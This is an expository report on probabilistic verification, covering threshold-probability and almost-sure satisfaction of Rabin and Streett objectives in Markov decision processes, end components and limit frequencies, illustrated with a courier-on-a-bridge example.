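# Threshold-probability and almost-sure satisfaction of Rabin and Streett objectives in Markov decision processes

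## The two guarantees and the objectives they apply to

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model in which a controller picks an action in each state and chance then picks the next state. Engineers and computer scientists use MDPs to model robots, network protocols and other systems meant to run indefinitely. They often describe the behaviour they want as a property of infinite runs, such as "visit both posts again and again". Chance usually makes it impossible to guarantee such a property on every possible run, so designers ask for something weaker. Threshold satisfaction means that the property holds with at least a fixed probability below one, such as 0.95, and almost-sure satisfaction means that it holds with probability one. The two requirements depend on different features of the model, and a policy that meets the threshold requirement can fail the almost-sure one.

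This report covers both guarantees for Rabin and Streett objectives, which are standard ways to express a property of infinite behaviour as a condition on what happens infinitely often.

### Runs, policies and their probabilities

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a non-empty set of available actions for each state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the running example, a courier starts at a depot and must reach a patrol loop and visit its two posts forever. The states are the depot, post 1, post 2 and a river. At the depot the courier has two actions. The bridge leads to post 1 with probability 0.98 and to the river with probability 0.02. The road leads to post 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the courier at the depot to try again. From each post the only action leads to the other post, and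 no action leads out of the river. The robot in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) has a similar task. It watches two regions indefinitely, and in one of them it sees the event it is looking for with probability 0.8 per visit, so it may have to go back several times.

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has non-zero probability. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far, possibly at random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process in which only chance determines the next state. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) build this chain explicitly in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, where each of its states is a pair of an MDP state and a memory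 content of the policy.

The total probability of all runs that start with the history s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₖ is a product with two factors for each step, the probability that the policy picks aᵢ after the history up to sᵢ and the transition probability P(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁). If the courier always takes the road, the runs that begin with three failed attempts and then an arrival have total probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities uniquely to more complicated sets of runs, including every set that a Rabin or Streett objective describes. The value of an objective from a given state is the highest success probability that policies can reach or approach from there.

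### Rabin and Streett objectives

A Rabin objective is a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of states. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. For example, the owner of a website with two servers might be content if at least one server eventually stops crashing and keeps answering requests. Each server then contributes one pair, where B is the set of states in which it crashes and G is the set in which it answers a request.

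A Streett objective is a list of pairs (R, G), and a run satisfies it if, for every pair, visiting R infinitely often implies visiting G infinitely often. For example, a lift satisfies a Streett objective if it keeps coming to every floor from which people keep calling it. If the calls from a floor eventually stop, the lift doesn't have to keep going there. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) describes Streett objectives as strong fairness conditions and notes that every omega-regular property has both a Rabin form and a Streett form. Omega-regular properties are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton with a Streett condition can express.

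Rabin and Streett objectives are complements. A run fails a Rabin objective exactly when, for every pair, it visits B infinitely often or G only finitely often. Equivalently, for every pair, if the run visits G infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. This is a Streett objective with G in the role of R and B in the role of G. On the website, the owner's Rabin objective fails exactly when every server that keeps answering also keeps crashing. So a policy satisfies a Rabin objective with probability p exactly when it satisfies the complementary Streett objective with probability 1 − p. The two decision problems still differ, because a controller that maximises one probability minimises the other.

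Rabin and Streett objectives are both prefix-independent, so adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run succeeds. For the courier, a hundred failed attempts on the road don't affect whether a run that later reaches the loop succeeds.

The courier's task is a Streett objective with two pairs. In both, R contains all states; G is post 1 in the first pair and post 2 in the second. On this map a single Rabin pair also works, with the river as B and post 2 as G, because the posts alternate. On a map where the courier could also stay at one post, no list of Rabin pairs over these states would work. A pair that accepted the runs visiting both posts infinitely often would have to leave both posts out of B and include at least one of them in G. It would then also accept a run that stays at that post forever. On such a map, a Rabin objective needs extra information in the state,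 such as which post is due next, and an automaton can supply it.

### From a temporal formula to a product

Designers seldom write pairs of sets by hand and usually start from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL builds formulas from basic facts about the current state with "not", "or", "next" and "until"; "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations. The courier's task in LTL is "always eventually post 1, and always eventually post 2". The classical method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads the run as it unfolds, and then analyses the system and the automaton together. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, 2026) summarises this method for Markov chains.

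*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) gives a small example, the formula "always, a implies eventually b". If a is a request and b is its answer, the automaton needs two positions, "nothing outstanding" and "a request is waiting". A request without an immediate answer moves it to the waiting position, and an answer moves it back. The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in the "nothing outstanding" position infinitely often, which is one Rabin pair with B empty. For the courier, an automaton can wait for post 1, then for post 2, then pass through a "round complete" position and start again. The pair with B empty and "round complete" as G expresses the task on any map, including those where the courier can linger.

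*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) defines the product of an MDP and an automaton as follows. A product state is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state s and an automaton position q. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading s′, and with probability zero otherwise. The automaton therefore doesn't change the MDP's probabilities. The state (s, q) belongs to the product's B when q belongs to the automaton's B, and likewise for G. Any policy for the product also works in the original MDP if the controller keeps track of the automaton's position, so a memoryless policy on the product becomes a finite-memory policy on the original.

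Determinism matters because the position has to follow from the history alone. A nondeterministic automaton may accept a run by guessing, for example, that no further crash will occur. A controller cannot know whether that guess is correct while later transitions are still random.

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states the standard bound that every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton whose size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) gives the same bound for translating formulas that may also refer to the past into deterministic parity automata. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the highest number seen infinitely often to be even. Every parity objective has both a Rabin and a Streett form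 on the same states. Until recently, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Rabin automata were the default in probabilistic model checkers but scaled poorly. In practice, many specifications are short and yield small automata, as the request-and-answer formula does.

### Five guarantees

An objective is a set of runs, and a policy can satisfy it in several senses. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) defines three of them for reaching a target: sure, almost-sure and limit-sure. The table adds threshold and positive satisfaction, and each guarantee in it implies those below it.

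| Guarantee | Requirement | Courier, road open | Courier, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Under some policy, every possible run succeeds | No | No |
| Almost-sure | Under some policy, the successful runs have total probability one | Yes | No |
| Limit-sure | For every ε above zero, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε | Yes | No |
| Threshold, λ = 0.95 | Some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
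| Positive | Some policy succeeds with probability above zero | Yes | Yes |

With the road open, the courier keeps trying it until an attempt succeeds. The probability of still being at the depot after k attempts is 0.5^k, which tends to zero, so the courier reaches the loop with probability one. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, illustrate almost-sure winning in the same way, with a sender who repeats a message over a lossy network until it arrives. No policy gives the courier sure satisfaction. On the history where the road fails every time, a policy either picks the bridge at some point, which makes a run into the river possible, or never picks it, which makes a run that stays at the depot forever possible. Sure satisfaction does not depend on the probabilities, and Berthon and colleagues describe its analysis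 as treating chance as an antagonist.

With the road closed, the courier can only take the bridge and succeeds with probability 0.98, which meets the threshold of 0.95 but is less than one. No policy does better, because no other route is available.

Even while the road is open, the policy that takes the bridge at once meets the 0.95 threshold. A designer who asks only for 0.95 may therefore get a policy that loses one courier in fifty, even though an available policy loses none. Requiring success with probability one rules out taking the bridge.

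In a finite MDP, almost-sure satisfaction of these objectives depends only on the support, that is, on which transitions have non-zero probability. Threshold satisfaction also depends on the values of those probabilities, so errors in them can change whether the threshold is met. If the road's success probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the task remains almost surely achievable, only slower. But with the road closed, lowering the bridge's success probability from 0.98 to 0.94 makes the threshold claim false.

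In finite MDPs, limit-sure satisfaction, which requires success probabilities arbitrarily close to one, coincides with almost-sure satisfaction. If the courier tries the road at most k times and then takes the bridge, the probability of success is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5^k. This is 0.99 for k = 1 and 0.995 for k = 2, and it approaches one as k grows without reaching it. The policy that always keeps trying the road succeeds with probability one. De Alfaro and colleagues note the equivalence for reaching a target, and Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) recall it for parity objectives in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. It extends from parity to every omega-regular objective through a product.

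Almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction can differ when the player does not know which MDP is in force. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a deck of 53 cards in which one unknown card appears twice. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle any number of times, and must then name the duplicate. With enough draws, guessing the most frequent card succeeds with probability arbitrarily close to one, but some chance of a misleading sample always remains. An extra requirement can also make the two guarantees differ within an ordinary MDP. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies objectives about average payoff over short windows of time. The two guarantees agree for one such objective alone, but they can differ when the same policy must also satisfy a second one surely.

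Positive satisfaction, the weakest guarantee, requires only that the objective be met with non-zero probability. It is useful mainly alongside a stronger requirement. For instance, *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games in which some targets must be reached almost surely and others with non-zero probability.

### Why probability one still permits failure

Under the policy that always takes the road, the only failing run is the one on which the road fails forever. The model allows this run because each of its steps has probability 0.5. The run's probability is at most 0.5^k for every k, so it is zero. The runs on which the courier arrives at the first, second and third attempts have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the probabilities of all the successful runs sum to one.

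An objective can hold almost surely even if uncountably many runs fail it. Suppose the courier tosses a fair coin after each lap, and the objective requires heads on infinitely many even-numbered laps. A run fails if every even-numbered toss from some point on is tails. The odd-numbered tosses can land either way, so uncountably many runs fail. Their total probability is still zero, because the probability that every even-numbered toss is tails from a given point on is zero, and there are only countably many such points.

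Almost-sure satisfaction does not provide a deadline. The courier needs two attempts on average, but no fixed number is always enough. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand and are consistent with the guarantee. De Alfaro and colleagues prove the general version for reaching a target, showing that the number of rounds has a fixed upper bound if a player can reach the target surely, and that only the expected number is bounded if the player can reach it almost surely but not surely.

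### A bridge on every lap

Suppose instead that the courier reaches the loop by road and the bridge is on the route between the posts. The courier crosses it once per lap, and each crossing independently ends in the river with probability 0.02. The courier cannot wait at a post. Each lap succeeds with probability 0.98, as before, which is above 0.95.

The probability of completing n laps is 0.98^n, which is about 0.36 after 50 laps and 0.13 after 100, and tends to zero as n grows. The infinite task therefore has probability zero, so even positive satisfaction fails. The same is true for any fixed risk per lap, however small. A threshold of 0.95 on the whole run already fails at the third lap, since 0.98³ is about 0.94. To complete 100 laps with probability 0.95, the courier would need a bridge that holds with probability about 0.9995 per crossing.

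In a task without an end, succeeding on each lap with probability at least 0.95 does not guarantee that the whole run succeeds with probability at least 0.95. The run could reach that probability only if the risk per lap shrank fast enough. If workers halved the danger after every crossing, the risks would be 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, which sum to 0.04, so the courier would patrol forever with probability at least 0.96. That model needs infinitely many states, one for each condition of the bridge.

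Bounds over a finite horizon show the same decay. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) discusses barrier functions, which are non-negative functions of the state that are at least one in every unsafe state. If such a function starts at no more than η and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βH). If each lap is a step and the function is one in the river and zero elsewhere, then η is 0, β is 0.02, and the bound is 1 − 0.02H. The bound is 0.80 after ten laps, when the true probability is 0.82, but falls to zero after 50 laps, when the true probability is 0.36.

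Laurenti and Lahijanian distinguish two cases for an infinite horizon. If the safe region contains a part that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe is the probability of reaching that part safely. Otherwise, it is zero. Additive Gaussian noise falls under the second case because it can push the system out of any bounded region. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a similar equivalence for systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and random disturbances that can take any value in a known closed and bounded set. In these systems, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a non-empty set that no disturbance can push the system out of. In the courier's first map, the two posts form such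 a set, and the only risk is in reaching them. With the bridge on the loop, no such set includes the posts. End components are the sets of states in a finite MDP where a controller can remain forever while still moving between all the states in the set. The first general methods for probability-one verification are based on them.

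## Probability-one verification and limit frequencies, 1963 to 1997

### The first automated methods

Some problems in distributed computing can be solved only if the processes may toss coins, but the effects of the tosses are hard to work out by hand. In the early 1980s researchers began looking for ways to check randomised programs by machine. Katoen (2016) writes in *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* that the first papers focused on whether a program satisfies a property with probability one.

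Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1982), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, studied processes that share a finite set of states. Each process moves according to its own Markov chain, and a scheduler decides whose turn it is. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the program to reach a set of goal states with probability one under every fair scheduler, meaning one that keeps giving each process a turn. A computer can check these conditions, and they depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

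For example, suppose two processes each have a coin, both coins show heads, and the program ends as soon as the coins differ. At each step, a scheduler picks a process, which tosses its coin. Whichever process it picks, the toss comes up tails with probability 0.5, so the program ends with probability one. As with the courier's road, a smaller positive probability would only make the program take longer on average.

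Fairness matters if the second coin is stuck on one side. A scheduler that always picks the second process then keeps the program running forever. A fair scheduler has to return to the first process infinitely often, and each return gives the program a new chance to finish. This kind of fairness is a Streett objective with one pair per process, in which R contains all states and G contains the states in which that process has just moved.

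Some early work went beyond probability one. Hart and Sharir (1983), in *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, presented several methods for computing the worst-case probability that a program terminates, and characterised probability one as a special case. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, moved from termination to temporal properties in general. Vardi's model has nondeterministic states, where a scheduler picks the next state, possibly based on the history, and randomising states, where the next state is chosen at random. An MDP fits this model if each action gets its own randomising state. For example, the courier's depot becomes a nondeterministic state that leads to two randomising states, "on the bridge" and "on the road".

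Vardi treats the scheduler as an opponent, so a program is correct if the property holds with probability one under every scheduler. The designer of a controller instead wants to know whether the property holds with probability one under some policy. In the courier's map, such a policy exists because the courier can take the road, but verification fails because a scheduler might choose the bridge. A property holds with probability one under every scheduler exactly when no scheduler gives its complement positive probability. To verify a Rabin objective in this sense, one therefore searches for a scheduler that satisfies the complementary Streett objective with positive probability.

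Vardi's algorithm took triply exponential time in the length of the formula. The 1985 paper contained a shortcut that would have reduced this to doubly exponential time, but Vardi later found an error in it, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) report in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. Their algorithm runs in doubly exponential time in the formula and quadratic time in the program, and they prove that the double exponential is unavoidable. For a program without a scheduler, which is a Markov chain, the time drops to exponential in the formula and linear in the program. The dependence on the program matters most in practice, since programs tend to be large and specifications short.

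Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoid full determinization by translating the undesirable runs into an automaton that may be nondeterministic until it first reaches an accepting state but is deterministic from then on. This is enough because the scheduler only has to produce an undesirable run with positive probability, so the nondeterministic choices only have to be right some of the time. For an automaton with n states, this construction needs 2^O(n) states, while Safra's 1988 translation to a deterministic Rabin automaton needs 2^O(n log n).

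### Why the support is enough in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, a bottom component is a set of states that can all reach each other and that no transition leaves. With probability one, a run eventually enters a bottom component and then visits all of its states infinitely often. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use this property throughout.

A run of a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits each of its states infinitely often. Suppose the chain has n states and its smallest non-zero transition probability is p. From every state, some path of at most n steps leads to a bottom component, and the run follows that path with probability at least pⁿ. The probability of still being outside every bottom component after m blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − pⁿ)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. The same argument applies to each state of the bottom component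 that the run enters, because from anywhere in the component the run reaches that state within n steps with probability at least pⁿ.

The value of p determines how fast the bound falls, but the limit is zero for every positive p. If each attempt to take the courier's road succeeds with probability 0.01, the probability that the courier is still at the depot is about 0.90 after ten attempts but only 0.00004 after a thousand.

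Whether a Rabin or Streett objective holds with probability one in a finite Markov chain thus depends only on the chain's graph. A Rabin objective holds almost surely exactly when every reachable bottom component contains, for at least one pair, a state of G and no state of B. A Streett objective holds almost surely exactly when, for every pair, each reachable bottom component that contains a state of R also contains a state of G. The exact transition probabilities affect the success probability only if some reachable bottom components satisfy the objective's condition and others do not. The success probability is then the probability of reaching a component that satisfies it.

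Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's algorithm for Markov chains removes the temporal operators from a formula one at a time, starting with the innermost. For a subformula "φ until ψ", it follows paths in the graph to sort the states into those where the subformula holds with probability one, those where it holds with probability zero, and those in between.

For a courier who always takes the bridge, the formula "not in the river until at post 1" holds with probability one from both posts and probability zero from the river. From the depot, it holds with probability q = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. If several states have probabilities strictly between zero and one, each has one such linear equation, and the system has exactly one solution. If the courier always takes the road instead, the depot has probability one and needs no equation, because no path from it leads to the river and post 1 always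 remains reachable.

The algorithm then replaces the subformula with a new atomic proposition. Each state where the subformula has probability strictly between 0 and 1 is split into two, one for the runs that will satisfy the subformula and one for the runs that won't, and the transition probabilities are adjusted to match. After the last replacement, the formula has no temporal operators left, and the algorithm only has to check it in the initial states. Each replacement at most doubles the size of the chain, so the running time is exponential in the length of the formula. The graph of each new chain depends only on the graph of the previous one, so a test for probability one doesn't need to solve the equations.

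### End components

The argument about bottom components does not carry over directly to an MDP, because a policy can have unlimited memory, and fixing such a policy may produce a Markov chain with infinitely many states and no bottom component. End components are used instead. An end component consists of a non-empty set of states and, for each of them, at least one available action. The chosen actions cannot lead out of the set, and they are enough to get from every state in it to every other. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis work with sets of this kind, and Luca de Alfaro's thesis *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (1997) made them the basis of a general theory under the name "end components".

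On the courier's map, the two posts with their actions form an end component, and so does the river. The depot belongs to none, because both of its actions may lead away from it and the courier can never return. End components can overlap. An example is an MDP with two states, g and b, each with a "stay" action and an action that moves to the other state with certainty. State g with its "stay" action is an end component, and so is b with its own. The two states together with both moves form a larger one, with or without either of the "stay" actions.

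If a controller chooses uniformly at random among an end component's actions in each state, the end component becomes a bottom component of a Markov chain, and the run visits every state in it infinitely often with probability one.

Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability p > 0, regardless of the run's history. After any given point, the probability that the run takes a in s at least m more times and misses s′ on the first m of them is at most (1 − p)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. There are only countably many points from which the misses could begin, so with probability one, a run that takes a in s infinitely often also visits s′ infinitely often. Since a finite MDP has only finitely many combinations of s, a and s′,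 this holds for all of them at once with probability one, and the repeated actions lead only to repeated states.

It remains to show that the repeated states can reach each other. From some point on, the run takes only repeated actions. It still visits every repeated state infinitely often, so it travels from each one to every other using only repeated actions. The repeated states and actions therefore form an end component.

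Whether a run satisfies a Rabin or Streett objective depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. An end component is good if a run that visits exactly its states infinitely often satisfies the objective. Under any policy, with or without finite memory, the probability of satisfying the objective is then the probability that the states visited infinitely often form a good end component.

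This also explains why almost-sure satisfaction in a finite MDP depends only on the support. Let W be the set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability one. Such a policy never takes an action that might lead outside W, because from there every policy fails with positive probability, and a prefix-independent objective gives no credit for what came before. The policy also has to settle into a good end component, so a path inside W leads to one from every state of W. The controller can therefore do the following:

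- outside the good end components, take an action that cannot leave W and that may bring the run one step closer to a good end component
- on entering a good end component, remain there and choose uniformly among its actions.

If the probabilities change but the support does not, the same actions keep the run inside W, and every path still has positive probability. The pⁿ bound then holds with a different p, so the controller still succeeds with probability one.

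The argument depends on the MDP being finite, since otherwise there might be no smallest probability p and no longest path n. Suppose a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on starts at 1, and steps right with probability q and left otherwise. The walker reaches 0 with probability one if q = 0.5 but with probability only 2/3 if q = 0.6, although the same steps are possible in both cases.

### State-action frequencies and the flow equation

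Operations researchers described long-run behaviour differently, about twenty years before automated verification began. In 1963 Cyrus Derman studied policies through their state-action frequencies. For a policy and a number of steps T, let x_T(s, a) be the expected share of the first T steps in which the run is in state s and takes action a. The limit frequency x(s, a) is the limit of this share as T grows. A courier who always takes the bridge has a limit frequency of 0.49 at each post, 0.02 in the river and zero at the depot.

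The limit does not always exist. Suppose a run in the two-state MDP spends one step in g, two in b, four in g, eight in b and so on. The share of steps spent in g is close to 2/3 at the end of each long stay in g and close to 1/3 at the end of each long stay in b, so it does not converge. Finite-memory policies avoid this problem because, as Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, they turn the MDP into a finite Markov chain, where long-run averages exist for almost all runs.

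Limit frequencies satisfy a conservation law. Each step of a run starts in the state where the previous step ended, so over T steps the number of times the run leaves a state and the number of times it enters that state differ by at most one. After division by T, the difference is at most 1/T, which vanishes in the limit. For every state s′, this gives the flow equation:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · P(s, a, s′)

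The left side is the frequency with which the run leaves s′, and the right side is the frequency with which it enters s′. A step from s′ to itself counts on both sides.

De Alfaro proved in his thesis that the state-action pairs with positive limit frequency form a union of end components. The proof uses only the flow equation.

Suppose x(s, a) is positive and a leads from s to s′ with positive probability. Then the right side of the equation for s′ is positive, so the left side is too, and some action in s′ also has positive frequency. Actions with positive frequency therefore lead only to states with positive frequency.

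Now draw an edge from s to s′ whenever some action a with positive frequency x(s, a) can lead from s to s′. Suppose that for one of these edges, no path leads back from s′ to s. Let C be the set of states reachable from s′, including s′ itself, so that s is not in C. Summing the flow equations over C shows that the total frequency of steps starting in C equals the total frequency of steps ending in C. No edge leaves C, so every step that starts in C also ends in C, and the steps that enter C from outside must have total frequency zero. But the edge from s to s′ enters C from outside with frequency at least x(s, a) · P(s, a, s′), which is positive, a contradiction.

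So whenever an edge leads from one state to another, some path leads back. The states with positive frequency therefore split into groups whose members can all reach each other, with no edges between groups. Each group, together with its positive-frequency actions, is an end component.

In the courier example, suppose the road had a limit frequency of 0.1. The courier would leave the depot state with frequency 0.1, counting failed attempts, but would enter it with frequency only 0.05, because half of the attempts lead to post 1, from which the courier never returns. These two frequencies must be equal, so the road's limit frequency must be zero.

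If the limits do not exist, a modified form of the theorem still holds. There are finitely many pairs and all shares lie between zero and one, so all the shares converge along some sequence of growing values of T. Their limits along that sequence satisfy the flow equation, and the same proof applies to them.

Brázdil and colleagues give a partial converse. They take any non-negative solution x of the flow equation and define a memoryless policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s. Within each bottom component of the resulting chain, the actions occur in the proportions given by the solution. Each component's share of the total weight depends instead on how the run reaches that component from the initial state.

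### Equal frequencies and unequal probabilities

For a memoryless policy, the limit frequencies determine the success probability, which is convenient because frequencies obey linear equations. The groups in the theorem are then the bottom components that the run can reach, and the total frequency of each component equals the probability of reaching it. For the courier who always takes the bridge, the good component consists of the two posts, each with frequency 0.49, so the success probability is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

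For policies with memory, limit frequencies do not determine the probability of satisfying the objective. In the MDP with the states g and b, suppose the objective is the single Rabin pair B = {b}, G = {g}, so that a run succeeds if it eventually stays in g forever. The run starts in g. The lottery policy moves to b at the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in g, then never moves again. The alternating policy proceeds in rounds k = 1, 2, 3, ..., spending 9k steps in g and then k steps in b in round k.

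Both policies have a limit frequency of 0.9 in g and 0.1 in b. In the long run, nine in ten runs of the lottery policy spend all their time in g and the rest spend none, whereas every run of the alternating policy spends 90 per cent of its time there. The action frequencies also agree. After n rounds, the alternating policy has taken 5n(n + 1) steps, of which only 2n were moves between the states, or 20 of 550 steps after ten rounds and 200 of 50,500 after a hundred. In the limit, the moves have frequency zero under both policies.

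Yet the lottery policy satisfies the Rabin pair with probability 0.9, while the alternating policy satisfies it with probability 0 because it always returns to b. The lottery policy satisfies the complementary Streett pair, with R = {g} and G = {b}, with probability 0.1, and the alternating policy satisfies it with probability 1. A policy that always stays in g satisfies the Rabin pair surely.

The theorem on frequencies is consistent with this. The pairs with positive frequency are "stay in g" and "stay in b", which are two separate end components. A run of the lottery policy settles into one of them. A run of the alternating policy repeats the larger end component that contains both states and both moves, but the moves become too rare to have positive limit frequency.

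Limiting the memory does not remove the problem. Suppose one policy moves from g to b with probability 1/9 at each step in g and returns at once. Its limit frequencies are 0.8 for staying in g and 0.1 for each of the two moves. A second policy tosses a fair coin at the start. After heads it stays in g forever, and after tails it moves from g to b with probability 1/4 at each step in g and returns at once. Averaged over both outcomes, its frequencies are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy succeeds with probability zero and the second with probability 0.5, although the second only has to remember how the coin landed.

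An average over runs can hide how a single run behaves. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with a file server that gives each user a connection of 2000 kB per second with probability 0.2 and one of 20 kB per second with probability 0.8. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which is a sensible measure for the operator but does not show that a user who needs at least 1500 kB per second has a 20 per cent chance of getting it. A threshold requirement on a Rabin or Streett objective resembles the user's question because it concerns the share of successful runs. Because it averages over runs, a long-run average reward for states and actions gives the lottery policy and the alternating policy the same value, which matters for attempts to translate these objectives into rewards.

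The limit frequency of b is still a lower bound on the probability of visiting b infinitely often, because a run that visits b only finitely often contributes nothing to the frequency and any other run contributes at most one. A policy with a limit frequency of 0.1 in b therefore satisfies the Rabin pair with probability at most 0.9, and the lottery policy achieves exactly 0.9. More generally, a policy that spends a positive share of its time in B does not almost surely satisfy an objective consisting of one Rabin pair.

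### Infinitely many visits with frequency zero

The converse of the bound is false, because a run can visit b infinitely often even if the limit frequency of b is zero. Suppose a policy is in b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and in g at all other steps. It visits b 10 times in the first thousand steps and 20 times in the first million. The limit frequency of b is zero and that of g is one, as under the policy that never leaves g. The policy that never leaves g surely satisfies the Rabin pair, but the powers-of-two policy surely violates it because every run visits b infinitely often.

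No finite-memory policy can behave like this. Under such a policy, a finite MDP becomes a finite Markov chain, and almost every run ends up in a bottom component. The average time between visits to a state there is finite, so every state that the run visits infinitely often has a positive frequency. In the two-state MDP, for example, a deterministic policy with 50 memory states produces a run that eventually repeats a cycle of at most 100 steps, so if the run keeps returning to b, it spends at least 1% of its steps there in the long run. To make the visits ever rarer, a policy has to keep an unbounded count.

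This makes frequencies somewhat useful again for policies that run on real hardware with a fixed amount of memory. With probability one, an event occurs infinitely often in an individual run of such a policy exactly when it occurs with positive frequency. The earlier difficulty with averages over several runs remains.

Some later work puts a requirement on the frequency itself. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, extend LTL with an operator Gᵖ, which requires a formula to hold at a share of at least p of the positions in a run. If the share keeps fluctuating, the lowest level it keeps returning to must be at least p. The table compares the Rabin pair with the requirement to spend at least 90 per cent of the run in g.

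| Policy | Limit frequency of b | Probability of satisfying the Rabin pair | Probability of at least 90% of the time in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Powers of two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always g | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The alternating policy satisfies the frequency requirement on every run, so it is better than the lottery policy by this standard. The appropriate standard depends on what b represents. A small share of time in b may be acceptable if b is a brief outage, but if each visit to b damages the equipment, the damage grows without limit even when the visits occur only at powers of two.

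Frequency requirements can make infinite memory necessary. In an example by Forejt and Krčál, a network service must shut down for maintenance infinitely often, but queries may go unanswered only with frequency zero. The service misses queries that arrive during maintenance. A finite-memory policy that keeps scheduling maintenance does so with positive frequency and therefore misses too many queries. A policy that starts maintenance only on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the waiting state meets both requirements. Finite memory is always sufficient for ordinary LTL formulas.

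Although a policy may need infinite memory, Forejt and Krčál compute the maximum probability in time polynomial in the model and doubly exponential in the formula, as for ordinary LTL. Their result covers the whole logic for Markov chains, but for MDPs it covers only formulas in which every frequency bound is one and negation applies only to atomic propositions. The proof for MDPs is difficult partly because a policy may do pointless or harmful things with frequency zero, and all such behaviour has to be removed before a simpler policy can be constructed.

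*Long-Run Satisfaction of Path Properties* (Baier, Bertrand and colleagues, 2019) studies a related measure, the long-run average of the probability that the rest of the run satisfies a property. For a property such as "reach post 1 without passing post 2", the rest of the run may satisfy it from one position but not from the next, so the average gives new information. A Rabin or Streett objective is prefix-independent, so the rest of the run satisfies it either from every position or from none. The long-run share of satisfying positions on any single run is therefore one or zero, and the average of that share over all runs is the probability of satisfying the objective.

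## Deciding both questions for Rabin and Streett pairs, 1990 to 2019

In 1990 Courcoubetis and Yannakakis extended their methods to computing the maximum probability with which a policy can satisfy an omega-regular property of an MDP. In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger credit de Alfaro with a polynomial-time algorithm for computing this probability for Rabin objectives, and report that it can also be computed in polynomial time for Streett objectives.

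The method that came out of this work first finds the good end components, then determines how reliably a controller can reach one of them. Both questions share the first stage, which depends only on which transitions have positive probability. In the second stage, a graph search answers the almost-sure question, while the threshold question needs the exact probabilities and a linear program.

### Finding the good end components

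An MDP can have too many end components to list. If each of 20 states has an action that stays there and, for every other state, an action that moves to it with probability 1, then every non-empty set of these states is an end component, so there are more than a million. The algorithms therefore work with maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one. The union of two end components that share a state is also an end component, so maximal end components never overlap, and an MDP with n states has at most n of them.

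To find the maximal end components, an algorithm splits the graph into groups of states that can all reach each other. It deletes every action that might lead out of its group, then every state with no action left, and repeats all of these steps until nothing changes. On the courier's map, the depot is one group, the two posts together are another, and the river is the third. Both of the depot's actions might lead to another group, so the algorithm deletes them and then the depot. The posts and the river remain as the two maximal end components.

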